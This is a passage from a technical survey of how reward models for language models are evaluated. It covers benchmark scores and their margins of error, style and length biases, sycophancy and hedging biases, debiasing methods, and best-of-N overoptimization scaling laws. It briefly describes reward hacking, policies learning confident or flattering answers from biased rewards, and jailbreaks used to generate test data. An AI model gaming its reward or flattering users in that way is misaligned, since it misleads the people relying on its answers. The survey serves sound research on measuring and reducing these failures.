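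Scores reported in 2026 are a little higher than the published best. *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reported 85.0 for a judge that follows a written procedure and looks up rubrics, checklists and tools as needed. The underlying model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, scored 81.1 without the procedure and 77.7 with the same resources pasted straight into its prompt. The judge reached 86.0 with extra reference material for individual items, which the other reward models in the comparison did not have. *PoEM* (September 2026) still used the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 as its example of a strong reward model. The smaller models in that family score between 61 and 76.

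Precise instruction following remains difficult. In October 2026, *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* reported 55.0 for its own judge, built on a 4-billion-parameter model, and 41.9 for the best of the others it compared. These comparisons provide little evidence about the strongest models now available, because the closed models in Chen and colleagues' table, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024. Both score about 65.

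### How much of a score is luck

The prompts in a benchmark are a sample of the prompts that testers could have used, and another sample would give a somewhat different score. If a reward model's true accuracy is $p$ and the test has $n$ independent prompts, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

and about 95% of samples give a result within 1.96 standard errors of the truth. For the best score on precise instruction following, this is

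$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.663 \times 0.337}{160}} \approx 0.073,$$

or about 7 points either way. The true accuracy could easily be anywhere between 59% and 74%. For the best Factuality score the margin is 3 points, and for the best Focus score it is about 1.

Gemini 2.5 Pro came second on precise instruction following with 61.9, getting 99 prompts right against the leader's 106. Both models judged the same prompts, so the comparison is more precise than their separate margins of error suggest, because prompts that both got right or both got wrong cancel out. By the usual approximation, a lead of seven prompts is distinguishable from luck only if exactly one model was right on about a dozen prompts or fewer. Testers can check this in Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reward Modeling* database, which includes item-level results on RewardBench 2 for 188 models.

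The margin of error on the overall average of 84.1 is about 2 points (treating Ties as a simple pass rate). About two-thirds of the variance in that average comes from precise instruction following and Ties, which together contain only 14% of the prompts. The reward models ranked eighth to fifteenth average between 76.7 and 75.3, so their order means very little. The 0.9-point lead of Chen and colleagues' judge over Skywork-Reward-V2 also doesn't establish that the judge is better. Their comparison with the same underlying model, 85.0 against 81.1, is more convincing because the gap is larger and two versions of one model probably agree on most items.

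Adding prompts narrows the margin slowly, because halving it takes four times as many. Precise instruction following would need 640 prompts to bring its margin down to 3.7 points.

Chance affects scores in two other ways. Repeating a training run can change the result. Malik and colleagues list two reward models with identical settings that scored 72.9 and 71.9, and another such pair that scored 60.0 and 59.1. The top score in a table of more than 100 models is also probably slightly too high, because a model is more likely to come first when the sample of prompts happens to suit it. The formula doesn't account for wrong labels, and adding more prompts wouldn't correct them.

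### Preference Proxy Evaluations

Frick and colleagues' benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, has two datasets, one of people's votes and one of answers that a program can check. The researchers did not write bad answers themselves or prompt models to produce them.

The 16,038 votes come from a random sample of 50,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons. The team balanced the sample so that 20 strong models appeared equally often, then removed duplicates, personal information and harmful content. The prompts cover more than 121 languages, though over half are in English. Frick and colleagues measure how often a reward model agrees with the voter. They also use the votes to rank the 20 models and compare that ranking with the one implied by the reward model's choices. A reward model that makes many random errors on single votes may still rank the models well, because random errors average out over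 many votes in a way that a consistent bias toward one model's style does not.

The other dataset has 2,555 prompts with 32 answers each, or 81,760 answers in total. The prompts cover general knowledge, mathematics, graduate-level science, programming and instruction following. Four language models wrote the answers, but all the answers to a given prompt came from the same model, so a reward model can't succeed by recognising the stronger model's answers. With 32 answers per prompt, testers can also search for the highest-scoring one. To measure ordinary accuracy, the team drew five pairs per prompt, each with one right and one wrong answer.

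These pairs are hard even for the best reward model, Athene-RM-70B, which picked the right answer 69% of the time. Nothing scored above 63% on the science questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 68% as a judge with one prompt template and 59% with another. That 9-point gap is larger than the gaps between most of the reward models in the table. A baseline that looked only at length scored 46% overall and 31% on programming, so preferring long answers doesn't help on this test.

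Five pairs from one prompt carry less information than five pairs from different prompts, because a hard prompt tends to cause errors on all five. The margin of error on the 69% is therefore between 0.8 points, if all 12,775 pairs were independent, and 1.8 points, if only the 2,555 prompts were. Athene's one-point lead over Claude could be due to chance under either assumption.

Votes and checked answers rank competent reward models in somewhat different orders. Malik and colleagues ran 17 of their own reward models on both benchmarks and found a correlation of 0.89 between RewardBench 2 scores and accuracy on the votes. Much of that correlation comes from three very poor models, some or all of them trained on deliberately reversed labels, which any sensible test would place last. Among the other 14, the correlation in the published scores is only about 0.46, while the correlation between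 RewardBench 2 scores and correctness scores on the original RewardBench stays at about 0.9. Agreeing with voters and spotting the correct answer are therefore partly separate skills among competent models, so a developer who cares about both needs to test them separately.

### RMB and tests for longer work

RMB, which Zhou and colleagues released in 2024, combines real users' prompts with preference labels from a judge model. It has a pairwise version and a best-of-N version, in which the reward model must score the best answer above every other candidate. Malik and colleagues chose checkable answers for their benchmark partly because preference labels like RMB's are subjective.

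Most of these benchmarks use fairly short answers. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) covers long ones. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.4 on it and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 73.6, both below the best scores on RewardBench 2. Scalar models make up most of the top performers there, despite the shift toward judges in recent training reports. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) tests reward models on the reports that research systems write.

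Testers also learn little about how a reward model ranks the other answers if it only has to pick the best one. That ranking matters when training uses the scores of every sampled answer. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) tests how well judges evaluate instruction following, and Chen and colleagues report results on it as a Kendall correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. Their own judge averaged 0.52 and Gemini 3 Flash 0.51. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2, which leads the RewardBench 2 table in precise instruction following, averaged 0.13.

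Agents are harder to fit into this format. An agent's "answer" is a long record of actions, such as clicks on a website. AgentRewardBench (2025) tests whether automatic evaluators judge such records correctly. Yang and colleagues note that a complex task may have several valid outcomes, whose quality can depend on much later consequences, and that an agent often sees only part of its environment. An evaluator that reads only the agent's record has the same limited view, so it may approve a booking that looks complete on the screen but never went through.

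## Testing with small errors and changes of style

Testers can check whether a reward model prefers the right answer for the right reason by changing one thing at a time. The score should fall when they insert a small error and stay roughly the same when they change only the wording or layout. Testers need both checks, because a reward model that lowers the score after every edit would pass the first, and one that scores every answer zero would pass the second.

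*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a reward model failing both checks. The model scored three short explanations of Schrödinger's cat. The correct explanation, that the cat illustrates quantum superposition, scored 4.48. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the explanation wrong but lowered its score only to 4.47. Adding seven words of padding to the wrong version raised its score to 4.66.

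### How RM-Bench inserts errors

RM-Bench has 1,327 prompts: 129 for chat, 441 for safety, 529 for mathematics and 228 for programming. GPT-4o wrote both the right and the wrong answer to most of them.

For chat, the team used a many-shot jailbreak, a long prompt full of examples of unwanted behaviour, to make GPT-4o insert factual errors into its own correct answers to factual questions. Human annotators confirmed that the original answers were correct and that the altered ones contained the errors. For mathematics and programming, the team sampled several GPT-4o answers to each problem, checked them with known solutions and unit tests, and kept one right and one wrong. GPT-4o made these errors without being told to.

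The safety pairs are much less subtle because, as in RewardBench, one answer refuses the request and the other complies. The team got needless refusals by instructing GPT-4o to be overcautious, and got harmful answers from an uncensored Llama model. This obvious contrast probably explains why the best reward model of 2024 scored 95.7% on safety but 54.5% on programming.

Each answer comes in three styles. GPT-4o normally writes long answers with Markdown formatting, such as headings and bold text. The team had it remove the formatting to make a detailed plain version, then summarise that version to make a concise one. In chat, the right answers average 423 tokens with Markdown, 351 in the detailed plain version and 40 in the concise one.

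### Nine comparisons for each prompt

The reward model makes nine comparisons, one for each pairing of a version of the right answer with a version of the wrong one. Liu and colleagues put the accuracies in a 3-by-3 table and average three groups of cells. Normal accuracy covers the three cells in which both answers have the same style. Easy accuracy covers the three in which the right answer has the more elaborate style, and hard accuracy covers the three in which the wrong answer does. The overall score is the average of these three accuracies, with the four domains counting equally.

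A respectable overall score can hide a failure on the hard cells. Suppose that a reward model picks the right answer 75% of the time when styles match, but also adds a bonus for each step up in style. Number the styles 0, 1 and 2, and write $s_c$ for the style of the right answer and $s_r$ for that of the wrong one. If the score differences contain normally distributed noise, and a step in style is worth 0.8 standard deviations of that noise, accuracy in each cell is

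$$\Phi\big(0.67 + 0.8\,(s_c - s_r)\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives the following percentages:

| Right answer | Against concise wrong answer | Against detailed wrong answer | Against detailed wrong answer with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 75 | 45 | 18 |
| Detailed | 93 | 75 | 45 |
| Detailed with Markdown | 99 | 93 | 75 |

Easy accuracy is 95%, normal 75% and hard 36%, for an overall score of 69%. A reward model unaffected by style, with 69% accuracy in every cell, would get the same overall score. In the 2024 results, a reward model built on Qwen2 and one called SOLAR had nearly equal averages (64.9% and 64.8%), but their hard accuracies were 34.5% and 69.4%. SOLAR did worse on the easy cells (57.5%) than on the hard ones, so it slightly favored plain answers.

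Hard accuracy measures more than style bias. Cutting a chat answer from 351 tokens to 40 removes useful content along with the style, so a low score may partly reflect a reasonable preference for fuller answers. That preference still doesn't justify choosing a false answer over a true one. The normal cells aren't perfectly neutral either, because the detailed wrong answers in chat are about 16% longer than the right ones.

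### Scores in 2024 and 2026

Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models in 2024. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest average score, 70.1%, but scored 46.6% on the hard comparisons, where the wrong answer is better presented. That is worse than random guessing. On hard comparisons in mathematics and programming it scored 28.4% and 30.7%, so it usually chose the wrong answer. A 340-billion-parameter NVIDIA model scores correctness and verbosity separately. Its correctness scores clearly separated right answers from wrong ones in safety, but overlapped heavily in mathematics and programming.

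These results no longer describe the strongest reward models. Chen and colleagues reported overall RM-Bench scores of 92.8% for the Llama-based 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 and 91.5% for their own judge. To average 92.8%, the Skywork model must have scored at least 78% on the hard cells, even if it was perfect on the easy and normal ones. However, RM-Bench has been public since 2024, and developers may have used it to choose among versions of their models.

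Smaller and differently built models still make many errors on hard comparisons. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) reports that the Qwen-based 8-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Reward-V2 scores 91.9% on easy comparisons, 85.7% on normal ones and 70.1% on hard ones. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports 31.5% accuracy on hard chat comparisons for the 1.7-billion-parameter version.

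### reWordBench

RM-Bench varies only length and Markdown. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) tested a much wider range of changes by applying 28 transformations to pairs from the original RewardBench. Most transformations make the same change to both answers, so the same answer should still score higher, even if the text becomes uglier.

The transformations fall into three groups. Controlled ones use fixed templates, for example to put quotation marks around the text or append a random web address. Naturalistic ones imitate the messy text that reward models receive in use. They use a language model to paraphrase the text, software to translate it into Spanish and back, or a program to add typing errors. The third group targets particular subjects, for example by renaming the variables in a program or adding a jailbreak to a harmful request.

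In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, every correct solution puts its final answer in a box, and every incorrect one puts it under the heading "Answer". When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, reward models' accuracy fell from above 95% to as low as 73%. The near-perfect original scores therefore depended partly on formatting.

All seven scalar reward models and all three judges in the study lost accuracy under the transformations, and larger models were not more robust. The scalar model that did best on the original pairs lost its lead under 18 of the 28 transformations. Some of the largest drops came from changes close to attacks, such as adding the comment "bad" after every line of a correct program and "good" after every line of a faulty one. A reward model could reasonably treat such comments as evidence of the program's quality. The large drops under paraphrase and typing errors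 are harder to justify, although the team did not guarantee that every paraphrase kept the original meaning.

Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to score paraphrases alike. For an answer $y$ with human rating $s$ and paraphrase $\tilde y$, they minimised

$$\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2 + \alpha\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2,$$

with $\alpha = 10$. The first term fits the rating, and the second penalizes any difference between the two scores. The table compares accuracy under standard training with accuracy after the repair.

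| RewardBench section | Original pairs | Transformed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 → 90.5 | 78.3 → 82.6 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 → 66.4 | 54.1 → 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 → 78.9 | 75.3 → 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 → 84.9 | 65.9 → 69.1 |

In the team's main result, the repair roughly halved the loss of accuracy on Chat Hard, from 16.6 points to 8.7. More than half of that improvement comes from the repaired model's lower accuracy on the original pairs. Some of the accuracy it lost there may have depended on artifacts such as the boxed answers, so accuracy on the transformed pairs is the better measure of the repair. That accuracy rose by three to four points in three sections and fell in Safety, which the training data did not specifically cover.

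The gains also extended beyond paraphrases, the only transformation used in training. On Chat, the loss under all other transformations fell from 15.9 points to 8.3. Later work on robust training, including *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), uses reWordBench as a test.

### Finding which features raise the score

Accuracy tests show that style affects a reward model's choices, but they don't measure how much each feature adds to the score. Comparing the average scores of answers with and without a feature is misleading when that feature is correlated with others. For example, if the negative film reviews in a dataset contain more typing errors than the positive ones, a reward model that penalizes typing errors will appear to penalize negativity.

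What testers want is the average treatment effect, the change in score when only the feature changes:

$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y^{(1)}) - R(x,y^{(0)})\big].$$

Here $y^{(1)}$ and $y^{(0)}$ are versions of the same answer with and without the feature. A language model can produce the missing version by rewriting the answer, but it tends to change other things too. GPT-4o, for example, corrects typos even when told to change only the feature. The comparison then measures the combined effect of the feature and the corrections.

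Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, correct for this by rewriting twice. They remove the feature from an answer that has it, have the language model put it back, and compare the two rewrites. Writing $\text{Re}(y,w)$ for a rewrite of $y$ that sets the feature to $w$, the estimate for such an answer is

$$\delta = R\big(x,\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,0),1)\big) - R\big(x,\text{Re}(y,0)\big).$$

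Both texts have now been through the rewriter, so its usual side effects should cancel out. For answers that lack the feature, the procedure is reversed.

To test the method, the team chose a feature that should not matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel, and added typing errors only to reviews that started with one. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant but also fixed the typing errors, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing only these two scores would make it seem that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points. A second rewrite, which started with a vowel again but had no typing errors, also scored −5.6, so the corrected estimate, which compares the two rewrites, is zero. Across the dataset, the estimates from the simple comparison and the single rewrite became more misleading as the team added more errors, while the estimate from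 the double rewrite stayed near zero.

The method assumes that the rewriter's side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that they add to the score independently of the feature. The first assumption could easily fail for length, because a language model may invent facts to lengthen an answer, but shortening one doesn't require new material.

The double rewrite gave much smaller effects for length than the simple comparison did on several leading reward models. Reber and colleagues suggest that reported length bias may come mainly from poor measurement. They also found that a reward model designed to correct FsfairX's length bias had improved less than it seemed to, and may have started penalizing complexity. These findings do not overturn the RM-Bench results, in which many reward models preferred a false answer with better presentation. The estimates describe only the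 reward model, and predicting how a policy responds to a feature's reward is a separate problem.

### Biases that remain in recent reward models

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models for several biases. Four were recent, including the Llama-based Skywork-Reward-V2, and the fifth was an older model built on DeBERTa, a small language model.

For length, they used school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (about 170 words on average) and a longer correct answer (about 480 words). A reward model without length bias would prefer either correct answer to the wrong one equally often. The DeBERTa model did no better than chance when lengths were similar but much better when the correct answer was long, which shows the familiar bias toward length. Several newer models showed the opposite bias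 and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Their developers had trained them on data curated to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected. However, each long answer was a single rewrite by a small Llama model, so new mistakes or clumsy writing may explain part of the effect.

The team also tested expressions of doubt. For a question that the reward model can answer, the scores should follow the order

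$$r(C) \ge r(C{+}U) \ge r(I{+}U) \ge r(I),$$

where $C$ is a correct answer, $I$ an incorrect one, and $U$ an opening such as "I'm not entirely sure". All five models instead preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same answer with a hedge. Hedging the correct answer reduced accuracy by an average of 22.6%. A policy trained on such scores could learn to sound sure whether or not it is right.

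Fein and colleagues also tested whether reward models favor answers that agree with the user. They took questions that each model answered correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then favored the user's wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. The Llama-based Skywork-Reward-V2 did so 31% of the time, and the 8-billion-parameter model released with RewardBench 2 did so 58% of the time.

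Fein and colleagues also report a sensitivity to the style of particular language models. They took 4,800 answers written by 24 models and measured how probable each answer was under ten language models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Common phrases are probable under every model, so for each language model $m$ they subtracted the median of the others:

$$\Delta s_m(x,y) = s_m(y\mid x) - \operatorname{median}_{p\ne m}\, s_p(y\mid x),$$

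where $s_m$ is the log-probability of the answer per byte of text. A high $\Delta s_m$ means that the answer reads more like model $m$ than like the rest. The rank correlation between this measure and the reward averaged about 0.1 in absolute size, and reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. Squaring these figures gives about 1% of the variation in reward ranks on average, and 4% to 16% in the strongest cases.

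The correlations are solid, but they don't show that style caused the higher scores. Answers that read like a stronger model's may simply be better, which is the confounding Reber and colleagues warn about. A double rewrite that changed an answer from one model's style to another's would be better evidence.

Some of these biases are easy to reduce. The team averaged a reward model's internal activations over answers with a feature, subtracted the average for answers without it, and removed the resulting direction from the activations before scoring. This reduced the biases for length and hedging, and also a bias toward answers in certain positions in a list. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 70.1% before the corrections and 69.3% with all three. The technique failed on agreement with the user, because it could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement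 with right ones or causing other damage. A simple correction also failed for sensitivity to model style.

### Values inherited from pretraining

A reward model can also favor some values over others for reasons unrelated to its preference data. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading reward models built on Llama or Gemma. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In earlier work with this method, a Gemma-based reward model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love" and a Llama-based one to versions of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preferences.

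To check whether this was a general pattern, the team used a psychologists' word list that separates agency (success, skill, capability) from communion (love, friends, relationships). Across 27 positive questions, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed for 27 questions about the worst thing ever. The differences were a moderate 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. Even the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten top-scoring tokens, with an average of 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, compared with 5 and none for Gemma-based models.

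The same split appears in the underlying language models' probabilities for these words, before and after instruction training. The researchers also found it when they trained their own reward models on identical data, and they describe it as surprisingly durable. This is strong evidence that the choice of base model affects the reward.

It is less clear how much this matters for ordinary answers, which are much longer than one word. Neither "Love" nor "Freedom" is wrong, so tests built on correct and incorrect answers would not detect the difference. But the preference came from neither the labelers nor the designers, and a policy trained on the scores could learn it.

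### Which repairs help on the hard cases?

Several research groups published methods for reducing style bias in 2026 and tested them on RM-Bench. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) compares three methods that adjust a reward model after training. A length penalty subtracts 0.001 from the score for every character. Length regression estimates how much of the score comes from length and subtracts that part. The paper's own method finds neurons whose activity tracks features such as length or exclamation marks, and sets each to its median value.

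In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) also edit the model's internal activity. They generated 500 pairs of answers that differed only in Markdown formatting. They then used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a network's activity into separate features, to find the ten features that responded most reliably to the formatting. Switching these off raised hard accuracy by an average of 7.3 points across six reward models.

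Other groups changed the training or design of the model. Wang, Donoway and Murfet estimated how each training pair affects the reward model's performance on RM-Bench, then retrained it with some pairs weighted more than others, a method they call patterning. One version uses three targets (easy, normal and hard), and another uses fifteen, with separate targets for different domains. In *AdaJudge*, Miao, Liang and Du (2026) changed how the model turns an answer into a score. A standard scalar model computes the score from the last token, while theirs also uses two summaries of the whole text.

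The table gives the change in percentage points from each method's own baseline. The SteerRM row shows that method's strongest main result, and the AdaJudge rows use last-token scoring as the baseline.

| Repair | Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length penalty | FsfairX | −6.0 | +1.4 | +9.7 | +1.7 |
| Length regression | FsfairX | −28.8 | −1.6 | +30.3 | 0.0 |
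| Neuron editing | FsfairX | +0.5 | 0.0 | −0.8 | −0.1 |
| Neuron editing | GRM (2B) | −0.5 | +0.4 | +1.9 | +0.6 |
| SteerRM | Tulu 3 (8B) | −5.5 | −0.2 | +10.3 | +1.6 |
| Patterning, 3 targets | Gemma 2 (9B) | −14.0 | −1.5 | +14.2 | −0.4 |
| Patterning, 15 targets | Gemma 2 (9B) | −5.6 | +0.6 | +10.2 | +1.7 |
| AdaJudge | Qwen3 (8B) | +0.4 | +2.9 | +8.2 | +3.8 |
| AdaJudge | Phi-3.5-mini | +13.1 | +5.8 | −13.6 | +1.8 |

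Only AdaJudge on Qwen3 raised hard accuracy substantially without lowering easy or normal accuracy. Its hard accuracy was still only 43.0%, and averaging over all the tokens reached 43.6%, though that lowered easy accuracy somewhat. On Phi-3.5-mini, AdaJudge raised the overall score from 58.0% to 59.8% but lowered hard accuracy from 34.7% to 21.1%, so a developer who looked only at the overall score would have seen an improvement.

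A repair can lower easy accuracy and still improve the reward model. In the worked example above, removing the style bonus would leave all nine cells at 75%. Easy accuracy would fall by 20 points, hard accuracy would rise by 39, and the overall score would rise by 6. A sound repair should therefore raise hard accuracy by more than it lowers easy accuracy, while normal accuracy holds steady. The length penalty, SteerRM and the fifteen-target version of patterning meet this standard, with overall gains of 1.6 or 1.7 points. Length regression overcorrects. It leaves FsfairX with 80% on the hard cells and 60% on the easy ones, so the model now favors shorter, plainer answers.

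Patterning uses RM-Bench to choose the training weights, so RM-Bench is a poor test of the result and the method needs a separate check. The fifteen-target version does better than the three-target version on RM-Bench, but on RewardBench 2, which did not guide the training, it lost 4.3 points while the three-target version lost 1.4.

*BiasReducer* leaves this question open. It edits only the final layer that produces the score, choosing the edits by how strongly scores in a new dataset depend on features such as length and confidence. Average hard accuracy over five reward models rose from 52.5% to 60.8%, but the published comparison omits easy and normal accuracy. Those averages also count every prompt equally, which gives more weight to the safety domain. Weighting the domains equally, as RM-Bench does, would give about 46.0% and 56.6%.

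The team also built a test from 1,000 human votes in which the shorter answer won against a longer one with at least as much formatting. Accuracy rose from 32.8% to 50.8%. But a reward model that always chose the shorter answer would score 100% on this test, so a higher score could mean that the bias was reversed rather than removed. Results from training are more reassuring. A Qwen3 policy trained with an edited reward model wrote answers averaging 285 words, compared with 331 for a policy trained with the unedited model, and a separate judge model rated their quality slightly higher (4.53 against 4.29 out of 10). A Llama policy's answers also became shorter, with almost no change in quality.

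None of these repairs helped as much as moving to the newer generation of Skywork's Llama-based reward model, which raised hard accuracy from 46.6% to at least 78%. Wang, Donoway and Murfet credit the large, carefully filtered training set for the newer family's resistance to style. In the open preference datasets they cite, the longer answer is preferred only 56% to 63% of the time, but reward models learn a strong preference for length from them. Filtering the data addresses the cause, but it is expensive, and it did not prevent the newer Skywork model from favoring confident wrong answers or agreeing with mistaken users.

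## Testing the reward model by searching many answers

The tests described so far use a fixed set of answers. When a reward model is used to pick answers, an answer can score very highly either because it is very good or because the reward model overrates it. A wider search finds more answers of both kinds. A fixed test includes only the overrated answers in its set, so it can understate how badly the reward model will do in use.

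Suppose 1% of a policy's answers have a flaw that makes the reward model wrongly score them above all the others. Only about 2% of random pairs include such an answer, so the flaw lowers pairwise accuracy by at most two points. But a sample of N answers includes at least one with probability $1-0.99^N$, and best-of-N then selects a flawed answer. This happens 15% of the time with 16 answers, 47% with 64 and 92% with 256. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point in general terms. At N = 64, about half of the selected answers come from the top 1% of scores, but that 1% has little effect on an average over pairs.

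### Drawing a best-of-N curve

A tester samples a pool of answers from the policy for each prompt and scores them all with the reward model. The tester then draws N answers from the pool, keeps the one with the highest score, and grades it by the gold standard. The best-of-N curve plots the average grade over many draws and prompts against N.

The tester can calculate this average without drawing anything. If the pool has $K$ answers ranked from the lowest score (1) to the highest ($K$), the best of N answers drawn without replacement is the one ranked $j$ with probability

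$$\binom{j-1}{N-1}\Big/\binom{K}{N}.$$

For example, a pool of five answers might be, from lowest score to highest, wrong, wrong, right, right and wrong. The ideal in the table is the chance that the sample contains at least one right answer.

| N | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's pick is right (%) | 40 | 50 | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| Ideal (%) | 40 | 70 | 90 | 100 | 100 |

This reward model scores the right answer higher in four of the six comparisons between a right and a wrong answer, an accuracy of 67%. But when it chooses among all five answers, it always picks a wrong one.

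Frick and colleagues, whose benchmark has 32 answers per prompt, compute three numbers from such a curve. The first is the height of the peak (50% here), which is the best result a developer could get by knowing when to stop. The second is the end point (0% here), which is lower than the peak only if the curve has turned down, a sign of overoptimization. The third is the average squared gap between the grade of the pick and the grade of the best answer available. For answers that are simply right or wrong, this is the average distance between the two rows, or 50 points here. The N at which the curve peaks is also useful because it shows how many answers a developer can search before the reward model's picks get worse.

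The start of the curve depends on pairwise accuracy. If a share $p$ of the policy's answers are right and the reward model has accuracy $a$ on pairs of one right and one wrong answer, sampling two answers instead of one changes the success rate by $p(1-p)(2a-1)$, which is positive whenever $a$ is above 50%. For large N, the curve depends only on the answers with the very highest scores. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, combine these two facts to get four possible shapes: a steady rise, a rise and then a fall, a fall and then a rise, and a steady fall. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists the same four.

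The curve is noisiest at its right-hand end, because each prompt contributes only one pick when N equals the size of the pool. With 500 prompts and a success rate near 50%, the margin of error there is about plus or minus 4 percentage points.

### How far a search moves the answers

Researchers often plot the curve against KL divergence instead of N. Let $u$ be the share of the policy's answers that score below a given answer. For a random answer, $u$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of N, its density is $Nu^{N-1}$, so the divergence is

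$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 Nu^{N-1}\log\!\big(Nu^{N-1}\big)\,du = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

For N = 16 this is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.8, and for N = 32 it is 3.47 − 0.97, or about 2.5. It takes 1,000 answers to reach 5.9 and 60,000 to reach 10. The formula assumes that no two answers tie, so the true divergence is smaller if the policy often produces the same answer.

### The scaling laws of 2022

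Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as better. The researchers held back a tenth of the pairs and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, by best-of-N or reinforcement learning, and tracked both the proxy and gold-standard scores.

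The proxy score kept climbing while the gold score rose and then fell. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ and the starting policy's average reward set to zero, these curves fit the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d).$$

Each method has its own $\alpha$, which measures how quickly the gold reward rises at first, and its own $\beta$, which measures how strongly overoptimization lowers it. The best-of-N curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. A curve that peaks at N = 32 would therefore return to zero only at about N = 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

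The researchers found these formulas by trial and error, and the second one can't be right near the start, where its slope is infinite. But they settled on the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, and the change was smooth enough to predict the peak gold score from the number of parameters. More preference data also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization, but these effects didn't follow a simple formula. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Using four times as much data helped substantially, but making four passes over the same data didn't help. A larger policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

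Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N to achieve the same improvement. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence can't be used to compare how much different methods optimise. This weakens one of Frick and colleagues' arguments for stopping at 32 answers, which is that doing so shifts the distribution about as far as reinforcement learning does. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. Adding a KL penalty to the reward had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, although they warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

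The design's main weakness is that the gold standard is a reward model from the same GPT-3 family as the proxies, and an error they share never appears as a gap between their scores.

### What later work has changed

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) supply the missing formula for the effect of training data in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Their gold standard is a 70-billion-parameter NVIDIA reward model, and their proxies are Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they measured the peak of the best-of-N curve, searching up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts. The peak grew in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, and this formula explained 95% to 99% of the variation. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fitted about equally well, but growth in proportion to $M$ or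 $\sqrt M$ clearly did not fit.

The team also proves a limit for a simplified case in which gold rewards are independent and normally distributed. If $K$ is the KL divergence from the starting policy, $\sigma$ the spread of gold rewards, and $p$ the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt, the gain in gold reward is at most roughly

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(pM)\}}.$$

Returns to data therefore diminish quickly. Raising $pM$ from a thousand to a million lifts the limit by only about 40%. The formula also suggests that further optimisation gains nothing once $K$ exceeds $\log(pM)$. Since the KL divergence of best-of-$N$ is close to $\log N - 1$, the largest useful $N$ grows in proportion to the number of comparisons. Nobody has yet confirmed this with human labels, and the experiments did not train a policy.

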